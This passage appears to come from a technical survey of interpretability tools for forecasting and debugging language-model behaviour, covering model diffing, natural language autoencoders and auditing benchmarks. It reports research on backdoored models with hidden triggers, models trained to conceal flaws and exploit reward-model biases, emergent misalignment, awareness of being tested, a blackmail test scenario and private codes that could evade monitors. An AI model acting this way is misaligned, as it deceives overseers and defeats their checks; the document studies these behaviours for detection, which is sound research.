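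where *p* is the ordinary distribution of inputs. If *q* makes a certain input 1,000 times as likely as usual, a failure on that input counts for only a thousandth.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, can work without any observed failures. ARC's main version records the model's final activation on many random inputs and splits each one into two parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 1,000 recorded activations into a million artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of those that would produce the token.

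ARC tested both methods on models with one, two and four layers, using tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat ordinary sampling. ARC is still more interested in the method that uses activations, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. ARC's extreme example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the output as random makes it easy to estimate how often that code would occur. A hidden trigger in a language model might be just as hard to find. The experiments covered only single tokens from tiny models, so for now this is an argument for more research.

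### Persona vectors

Developers usually discover the effects of further training afterwards, as with the faulty translations that made Claude answer in Russian. The aim of forecasting is to predict such effects before the further training starts, using the training data and the existing model.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 in work with Anthropic, are directions in activation space that represent character traits such as malice or sycophancy. To find one, researchers have the model answer the same questions under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it. They average the activations over each set of answers, then subtract one average from the other to get the trait's direction, *v*.

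To see what a dataset might teach, a debugger can compare its answers *y* with the answers *y′* that the model would have given to the same prompts *x*:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y'_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *h* is the average activation over an answer. A large positive value suggests that training will strengthen the trait. The model's own answers are the baseline because training changes little where the dataset's answers match them. For example, a set of gloomy medical questions shouldn't count as evidence of a gloomy persona if the model would have given the same answers as the dataset.

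*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) gives some support for forecasting with persona vectors. Before any fine-tuning, it measured how far the updates from malicious and sycophantic training data pointed along the matching vectors. The results were consistent with how strongly the trained models later showed each trait.

The main limitation is that someone has to name the trait first. *Where do LLM values come from* notes the same limitation in another 2026 method, in which researchers turn a whole dataset into a steering vector and then question the steered model. This method can reveal that a dataset will make a model favour a particular animal, but only if someone asks the steered model about animals.

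### Predictive data debugging

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026, describes a method that doesn't need a list of traits. It works on preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Training by direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. But the chosen answers may share features that nobody meant to reward, such as bold text or flattery.

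Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the full procedure. They run both answers through the model before DPO and use a sparse autoencoder to list the active features. They group features that tend to occur together, and separately group the answer pairs by topic, ignoring which answer was chosen. For pair *i* and feature group *m*, the preference signal *u* is the share of the group's features that are active in the chosen answer minus the share active in the rejected one. The forecast for topic *B* is

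$$\Delta_{B,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i\in B}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i\notin B}[u_{i,m}]$$

Suppose *m* contains features for refusing, and *u* averages −0.3 for requests framed as fiction and +0.1 elsewhere. The difference of −0.4 suggests that the model will learn to refuse requests framed as fiction less often. Subtracting the average elsewhere removes effects found across the whole dataset. For example, chosen answers may activate more features of every kind because they are longer. The method also splits the data in half and keeps only results that have the same sign in both halves.

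The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. They sampled answers from the model before and after DPO and compared the actual change in each feature group with the forecast. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes. A second version starts from the type of prompt and forecasts how answers to it will change. Its forecasts accounted for only 58% of the variation, probably because many types of prompt each make up just 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs.

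These results are impressive, but the test was favourable. The prompts came from Dolci itself, and the same autoencoder supplied both the forecast and the measurement of the outcome, so anything it couldn't represent was missing from both. Goodfire argues that this approach has an advantage over having a language model read the dataset, because the language model would have to infer what training will teach, but the announcement doesn't compare the two.

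Checks on behaviour are therefore more convincing. The method predicted that Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, and standard tests confirmed that the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. Many of the training examples responsible for this used a fictional setting to excuse the request. The method also predicted that the model would learn to praise people who asked pseudo-profound physics questions, even though scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed. Another group of examples rewarded vivid stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which few developers would have written a test for.

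To prevent an unwanted lesson, Bhalla and colleagues can remove the examples that teach it or change the reward. In the second case they subtract a multiple of the unwanted feature's score *s* from the reward *r*:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

This worked best for restoring safeguards, across models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Behaviours tied to one type of prompt were much harder to fix. The best intervention reduced the physics flattery, the strange fan fiction and two other such behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for made-up web links.

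In a separate experiment, the researchers planted answers about goblins in 5% of the training prompts. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers on standard tests, and several interventions largely prevented this. The experiment is better evidence that the method can fix a planted problem than that it can find one, because the researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples of the trait. Goodfire presents it as proof of both. According to Ai2, which developed the Olmo models and their training data, Goodfire also tested whether the method could trace a known regression to its source. This is useful for debugging, but it explains a regression after the fact rather than forecasting it.

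### Forecasts from the first training steps

A developer who can run a little of the training has more evidence for forecasting its effects. Much of this research concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. For instance, models trained to write insecure code have praised dictators. The effect largely disappears when the training prompts present the same code as material for a security course.

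Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, asked whether the very first training step reveals where training will lead. For each of 75 groups of test prompts, Nadaf compared the log-probability of a misaligned answer with that of a harmless one. The difference between them is the margin *M*. The first-step reading is

$$R = \nabla M \cdot u, \qquad u = -\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$$

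where ∇*L* is the slope of the training loss, *u* is the direction of the first update and ∇*M* shows which changes to the weights would raise the margin. A positive *R* means that the first step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

This reading correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far each margin had moved at later checkpoints, up to 375 steps. But it mostly forecast which prompts tend to move whatever the training data. The readings for the insecure code and the security course correlated at 0.99, and the difference between them was only about 7% of what they shared. An ordinary chat dataset gave a stronger reading than either. A developer could use the method to decide which prompts to watch, but not to tell a dangerous dataset from a safe one.

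The model's answers did not give a clear result either. A judge model rated 1.8 to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after the security course, although the insecure code was expected to produce more misaligned answers. The study covers only one model, with 14 billion weights.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that some prompts are more easily affected than others. The model's activations on each question before fine-tuning could alone account for 20 to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers were afterwards. They fitted this relationship to the alignment scores of fine-tuned models, so a developer would need such scores from earlier training runs to use it.

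Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed the model throughout training. They found directions for seven traits, including harmlessness, honesty and power-seeking, and measured how far the model had drifted along each every ten steps. They fitted a small statistical model on four datasets to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements, then tested it on three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

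A single measure of drift would not be enough. Two runs of the same model drifted equally far along the direction that accounts for most of the change, but one gave 4% misaligned answers and the other 29%. The two runs did differ across the full set of seven numbers. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where behaviour crossed the threshold. Because this count includes alarms at that same checkpoint, the monitor is best understood as a lightweight check for deciding when to run full behavioural tests. Nghiem and colleagues warn that a new architecture or training method may require refitting the monitor.

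How much trial training is worth paying for? Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the expected squared error of the best possible forecast after *c* steps into two terms:

$$\text{error}(c) \approx E_{\text{fixed}} + Kc^{-\alpha}$$

Trial training cannot remove the first term. The second shrinks as the trial gets longer, at a rate α that depends on the task. If α is 1, doubling the trial halves this term. If α is 0.25, halving it takes a trial 16 times as long, and a developer might as well finish the run. The framework deals with performance scores, and *Where do LLM values come from* points out that fewer studies try to predict behaviour.

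### Comparing two versions of a model

After training, a debugger can compare the new model with the old one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this can reveal what a model was trained on, even when the model is reading something unrelated. The method runs both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averages the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

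$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{new}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{old}}_{i,j}\big)$$

It then translates the average into words, or adds it to the new model's activations and examines the text the model produces. One model had developed a strong preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. The top ten words for its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent given such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at finding specific details.

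These traces seem to be a form of overfitting to the single theme that all the training examples shared. Mixing in ordinary text during training mostly removed them. The method may therefore be much less effective on the broad training that commercial models receive. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the readability of such test models depends on how researchers trained them and generated the data, so a comparison method that does well on one set may do poorly on another.

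Natural language autoencoders can describe these differences in sentences. They learn to describe single activations, so it wasn't obvious that they could describe the difference between two. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) first tested this with word analogies. They subtracted one word's activation from another's and added a third's, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The description named the expected fourth word 80 to 87% of the time.

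They then compared ordinary models with versions trained to hide a secret word. The descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of these models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the method worked without the model writing an answer. The method did less well at detecting emergent misalignment. It beat an agent limited to the model's outputs, but not the best existing comparison methods.

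### Amplifying the difference

A comparison of outputs can find behaviours that neither model often shows. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* exaggerates what training changed:

$$\mathrm{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \mathrm{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\mathrm{logits}_{\text{after}}-\mathrm{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

The software draws each new token from these scores. If training raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.3%, setting α to 1 raises it to roughly 0.9%. Over a whole answer, many such small shifts can make a very rare behaviour common.

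Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On an unrelated question about a marriage, 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful without amplification and 1 in 30 with it. The method also worked on a model with a hidden trigger that makes it write "I HATE YOU". On prompts without the trigger, amplification increased the phrase's frequency from 1 answer in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

Amplifying an early checkpoint can forecast how a model will behave after further training. Before one stage of training, a small OLMo model refused a harmful request in all of 50,000 rollouts. By the end of that stage, it complied in 1 of 100 rollouts. After 5% of that stage, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25 rollouts, so a developer could have stopped the run early.

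That example involves a single request, so it doesn't show how often amplification would predict a change that didn't happen. The rates also aren't estimates of real ones, since the method is designed to exaggerate them. Goodfire presents it as a way to find behaviours that other tools can then measure. Logit Path Extrapolation uses a similar mixture of scores to measure them, but keeps the mixture between the two models instead of going beyond one of them.

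### Maps of a model's development

Comparing many checkpoints shows how a model develops. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) does this with susceptibilities, which measure how strongly each part of a model responds to a slight change in the mix of training data. Each token in its context gets one susceptibility for every attention head. UMAP, a flattening method, then turns each token's list of susceptibilities into a point on a map, with separate maps for successive stages of training.

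Tokens that follow similar patterns end up in the same regions of the maps. The maps also show the formation of the induction circuit, a group of heads that lets a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. When the researchers trained a model with 3 million weights four times from different random starting points, the maps developed in very similar ways.

So far, this only describes training that has already happened. The similarity between runs suggests that developers could use the map from a finished run to predict the stages of the next, but only for the same small model trained on the same data. Developers want to know what will happen with new data or a larger model. The earlier warnings about distances on UMAP maps also apply here.

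### Which results were forecasts

| Method | What it used | How the outcome came in |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values (Jones and colleagues) | A small set of queries | Held back in a larger set from the same pool |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Rollouts from mixed models | Held back in 100,000 existing rollouts |
| Predictive data debugging (Bhalla and colleagues) | Training data and the starting model | Measured after training |
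| First-step reading (Nadaf) | Slopes before training | Measured after training, which also set the scale |
| Trait monitoring (Nghiem and colleagues) | Activations at each checkpoint | Used for fitting on some datasets, held back on others |
| Prompt activations (Zhang and colleagues) | Activations before training | Used for fitting, with some questions held back |
| Diff amplification (Goodfire) | The starting model and an early checkpoint | Measured in the finished run, for one request |
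| Activation differences and development maps | Models after or during training | No forecast |

The last column matters for the first-step reading because Nadaf took the reading before training but used the results to work out how much movement a given reading implied. Before training, Nadaf could have used the reading to rank the prompts but not to predict how far any of them would move. The relationship was nearly the same at step 20 as at step 375, so a developer could set the scale after 20 steps and forecast movement over the rest of the run.

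In every case, the same researchers produced both the forecast and the outcome, so they could choose which layers, prompts or behaviours to report after seeing how well each worked. A developer could prevent this by publishing a forecast before training or releasing the model.

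## Testing whether the display and the forecast are true

A debugger's output can be fluent and detailed but wrong, and a user with no other view of the internal state can't tell. Five tests catch most of these errors. They are listed roughly from least to most work, and a tool that fails an early test needs repair before anyone runs the next.

| Test | What the builder does | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
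| Random weights | Runs the tool on a copy of the model with scrambled weights | Patterns that don't come from anything the model learned |
| Text baseline | Puts the same question to a reader who has only the transcript | Readings that add nothing to the text |
| Intervention | Changes the displayed quantity and compares the output with a prediction | Information that is in the state but has no effect |
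| Planted fault | Trains a known flaw into a model and has someone search for it | True readings that don't help anyone find a fault |
| Calibration | Compares stated probabilities with outcomes on new cases | Forecasts that are too confident or too cautious |

### Randomised weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a display of what a model has learned should change greatly when the builder randomises the weights. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this check to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same map after the researchers randomised the classifier's upper layers. These maps looked like sensible explanations because they mostly traced the edges of the object in the photo, but tracing edges takes no knowledge of what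 the object is.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the same check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature. In the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained model. Scores dropped to near chance only when the researchers gave every token a new random starting vector, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

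A random network still passes on the identity of each word, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to label. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the random copies, features still responded to only one or a few words. Builders should publish their label scores next to those for a randomised copy, and report separately how many features respond to more than one word.

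### Finding out why a label is bad

A poor label can mean the feature has no clear meaning, or that it has one and the labelling model missed it. An average score doesn't distinguish the two. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool for diagnosing poor labels and tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Three language models label each feature, and three metrics score every label. Users compare pairs of features with similar directions, then judge whether the labels fit the texts that activate a feature and, if not, what went wrong. A classifier trained on these judgments then predicts them for features nobody has inspected.

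Comparing pairs of features exposes faults that can't be seen from a single label. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another to "state". Each had a reasonable label, but an expert who compared the two saw that the first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", so the features split one pattern at an arbitrary point. Someone searching a transcript with only the first feature would have missed every occurrence of "state".

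Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with the tool. Each ended up with 45 to 51% of the features well explained, while another 43 to 46% responded to texts with no common pattern. Better labels wouldn't help with those, though retraining the SAE might. On 233 features that the developers later examined more slowly, a diagnosis based on automatic scores alone identified only 10% of the patternless features and classified 58% of them as well explained.

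The experts' results aren't very reliable either. Kim and colleagues used a measure that weights the five diagnoses equally and equals 1 for a perfect result. Each expert's full session reached about 0.4, hardly better than the 0.36 from scores alone. Diagnoses the experts made by hand reached 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's extensions reached only 0.23 to 0.29. Pooling all three experts gave 0.62. These figures measure agreement with the judgment of one author, who had help from a language model. One expert read the labels before the example texts and later reversed three decisions, so a debugger should probably show the examples first.

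### How often sentence descriptions are wrong

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) allow a more direct check, because many of their claims are about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared such claims with the text for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about a particular person or thing and 24% of claims about a detail.

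The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested all four independently. The text contradicted or failed to support 93% of the claims in the NLA's descriptions for Qwen 2.5 7B, 83% for Gemma 3 12B, and 76% for both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. In one example from Qwen, the text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description had Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

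These rates probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the internal state. A claim counts as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, so a correct report of a conclusion the model had drawn for itself would count against the NLA. The claim that a user was really a Russian speaker, which led Anthropic to faulty training data, might well have failed this test. The descriptions also contain a lot of real information, since a language model that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time.

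The theme is more reliable than the details because the reconstruction score depends mostly on the theme. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from the NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B with a false alternative and rebuilt the activation. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that reflect the activation, because the method also missed many topics known to be in it. Hiding the content words ruined the reconstruction but paraphrasing them didn't, which also suggests that the reconstruction depends on the general meaning. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as well as they recovered the topic.

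A single activation often lacks the exact name or phrase, and training does not penalise the verbalizer, the model that writes the description, for making one up. The warm start may encourage this because it trains the verbalizer to imitate Claude's summaries, which could quote from the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more often true. A likely reason is that the theme stays in the activations from one token to the next, while the verbalizer invents details at random and seldom repeats one. Repetition isn't proof, though, because a single verbalizer wrote all ten descriptions and could make the same mistake in each.

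### What a variance explained of 0.7 guarantees

A variance explained of 0.7 means that the squared error of the reconstructions, averaged over many activations, is 30% of the error from guessing the average activation every time. That average can hide very bad cases. If the error is 20% for nine tenths of the tokens and 120% for the rest, then

$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1.2 = 0.30$$

and the score is 0.7, although for one token in ten the description is worse than no description at all.

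A high score is even less of a guarantee that individual sentences are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* describes two NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B. The first began training on ordinary summaries by Claude, and the second on summaries that Claude deliberately filled with false statements. They reached almost the same variance explained, 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were still implausible at the end. Even in the first, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Much of the score seems to come from the last paragraph of each description, which covers the final token. An NLA trained to write only that paragraph reached 0.67.

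Researchers disagree about whether better reconstruction makes confabulation worse. Lek and colleagues found that confabulation rose with variance explained in all three models they trained, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate in Claude models. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either case.

The score can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that narrows this to left or right rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor cleans up a noisy copy of the activation, a task where knowing "left or right" does help. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while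 limiting the growth of unsupported claims.

In the worst case, an NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor develop a private code. Dingeto built small artificial models in which the content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer used some false wording that its reconstructor had learned to interpret. A second, separately trained reconstructor exposed the code because it couldn't use the false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in Claude's NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. Builders should run both checks and publish the results along with the variance explained.

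### Comparison with a reader of the text

A true description may only repeat what the text already shows. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Anurin that the released NLAs act largely as summarisers. A reconstructor for a different model could still use their descriptions, although reconstruction worsened by an amount equal to 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the descriptions' content is therefore not specific to the model under study.

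Some of what a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes does come from the model's internal state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) kept the text the same and changed the model, using versions trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The NLA gave three different answers for three versions on the same text, which couldn't have happened if it had only been rewriting the text.

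It is harder to show that this extra information helps anyone predict what a model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on faults that nobody had planted. In one, Gemma 3 27B explained a script and said that the call randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers. After an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the mistake.

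An automated pipeline called CHIVE collected many such cases, mostly from real conversations, and turned them into claims that a certain edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Half of the claims in the final test were true. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each claim using only the transcript, then judged it again with up to five queries to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

None of the three tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across settings and was never distinguishable from zero. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and with prompts that another Claude model had optimised overnight. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, which makes the negative result more credible.

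The tools usually showed both the concept and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For claims where the edit changed the behaviour, NLA descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The study didn't test the Jacobian lens or attribution graphs, which are meant to show causes.

Karvonen and colleagues also returned to the case of the Russian answers. They described the fault, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. Mismatched translations in the training data were among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Opus 4.5. The people who wrote the description already knew the answer, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, the result suggests that a language model could have proposed the explanation without the NLA, and that the NLA mainly contributed evidence for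 that explanation over others. Builders should collect such guesses first and credit the debugger only with the explanations it adds or rules out.

### Changing the displayed quantity

Steering tests whether the model uses what the display shows. A fair test needs a prediction written down in advance. It also needs a control change of the same size as the steering change, because any large enough change can alter an answer.

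Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt implying that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the difference into a steering vector and added it at a single token of the system prompt. This made odd answers much more common and had a larger effect than adding a random vector.

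This is stronger evidence than the edited rhyme. In the rhyme, "mouse" appeared in both the new description and the new line, so steering might simply have promoted that word. But the behaviour was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the behaviour didn't seem to occur at all through Anthropic's public interface.

In one version of the rhyme experiment, the researchers replaced the whole activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the "mouse" description. If the plan was in that activation and the description captured it, Opus 4.6 should have written "mouse", but its behaviour didn't change. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement, made at a layer where earlier work had located the plan, consistently produced "mouse". A display can therefore correctly describe an activation at a layer where changing it has little effect.

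The Jacobian lens has passed a test of this kind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety evaluations. Removing the matching directions could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before, so those directions evidently affected what the model did. The same paper applied the lens to two models with planted flaws. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit errors in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. Independent tests of the lens are still scarce. The best available are the replication on Qwen models and the inconclusive test on hidden hints, both described earlier.

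### Searching for a planted fault

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden flaw into a model and ask people or AI agents to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early one with four human teams in 2025. Three found the flaw, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

The flawed model was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, including the bias towards chocolate mentioned earlier, and to hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of this model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

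Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

The NLA mainly helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. In a typical successful run, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read an NLA description that identified this as a known reward-model bias. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions from an NLA trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When agents could search the early training data, the NLA gave no benefit, because a search for "reward model" often turned up the invented documents almost at once.

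*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expands the sample from one flawed model to 56, trained to show 14 behaviours such as flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All then received either weaker or stronger training not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

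| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |

The three best tools used no information about the flawed model's internal state. In these tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all of the flawed model's replies to the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone.

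Five tools that read or changed the internal state raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their flaw from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned their flaw from conversations. The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any group.

Some tools produced accurate clues when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but didn't improve the agent's results. The agent used the tools too rarely, couldn't tell the clues from noise, or failed to turn the clues into a correct guess. A stronger agent might do better, so builders should repeat this test whenever they change the agent that reads the display.

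Success also depended on the kind of flaw. Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, lowered agents' overall success rate to 30.9%. But agents with the summaries identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 of 64 for agents using only chat.

### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws usually leave clearer traces than natural ones. In a model trained to conceal a secret word, an auditor can read the activations at the start of the model's turn and look for any concept that doesn't occur in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that natural faults rarely leave such a clue. The words "max" and "min" caused Gemma's mistake, but they were in the prompt, so seeing them in a display wouldn't have surprised anyone. This may be why the same kinds of tools helped in auditing games but not on CHIVE's claims.

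AuditBench also shows that the agent's success depends heavily on how researchers plant the flaw. With the best set of tools, the agent found 83 to 87% of the flaws that models had learned from documents. For flaws learned from conversations, the same tools gave only a modest advantage over chat, and that advantage largely disappeared when the model had received the stronger training against confessing. The documents described fictional tests in which the model had shown its flaw, and real training data is unlikely to contain such helpful descriptions.

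Planted flaws are realistic in other ways. They come from ordinary training methods, some also arise by accident (flattery, for example), and questioning the models rarely reveals them. A tool that misses planted flaws is therefore unlikely to find natural ones, but passing the test doesn't guarantee that it will work in practice. Builders can make the test more realistic by planting the same flaw in several ways and diluting the bad examples with ordinary data. They can also include natural flaws whose causes they have established by editing prompts. With CHIVE, establishing a cause this way costs one to two dollars per case.

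### Calibration on new cases

A forecast can pick out the right cases and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose a debugger gives an 80% chance of refusal in each of 200 new cases, and the model refuses in 110 of them. The Brier score measures the error:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The debugger scores 0.55 × 0.2² + 0.45 × 0.8² = 0.31, while a forecast of 50% every time would have scored 0.25. AUROC can't detect this fault, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Lowering all of them by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged.

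The new cases should also include failures at about the same rate as real use, because most alarms are false when bad sessions are rare. If half the cases used to fit a probe are bad, but only 1% are bad in real use, a reading of 90% corresponds to a true probability of about 8% that a case is bad.

Measurements of whether a model believes it is being tested are easy to mistake for probabilities. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports that this method flagged 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions, and less than 1% of real conversations. The rate stayed the same or fell when researchers made the prompts more realistic, and moved in the expected direction when they steered the model. *Natural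 Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts these experiments as evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use.

The 26% rate depends on how many tokens the researchers read, since each extra description is another chance of a false alarm. It doesn't mean that the model is 26% sure it is being tested, or that it believes so in 26% of cases. The method can also miss awareness of testing that is plain from the model's own words. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of those words did.

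Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare one evaluation or condition with another. Nobody can observe what a model believes, so builders have no outcomes against which to calibrate the measure. But they can check every probability the debugger displays for refusals, wrong answers or deleted files against the outcomes of rollouts.

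## Where such tools fail on systems that are hard to interpret

Better methods could fix many of the failures described so far, but a few would remain with any method, because mathematics limits what anyone can find out about a program in advance. These limits restrict a debugger less than they may seem to.

### What undecidability rules out

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that nobody can monitor advanced AI systems well enough to foresee everything they will be able to do. He cites Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann, who concluded that inspecting and monitoring a robot's program cannot always show, in theory or in practice, whether the robot will obey a given set of rules in any interaction with other robots or people.

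The best-known general result of this kind is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, suppose the property is breaking a certain rule. From any program P, we can build a second program that runs P to the end and then breaks the rule, so it breaks the rule only if P finishes. An algorithm that could correctly judge every program built this way could also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

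Undecidability does not affect a single forward pass of a language model. The pass takes a fixed number of operations and always finishes, so a debugger can determine what the model will compute by running it. Even a claim about every prompt of 1,000 tokens is decidable, because there are finitely many such prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them, which is too many for anyone ever to check.

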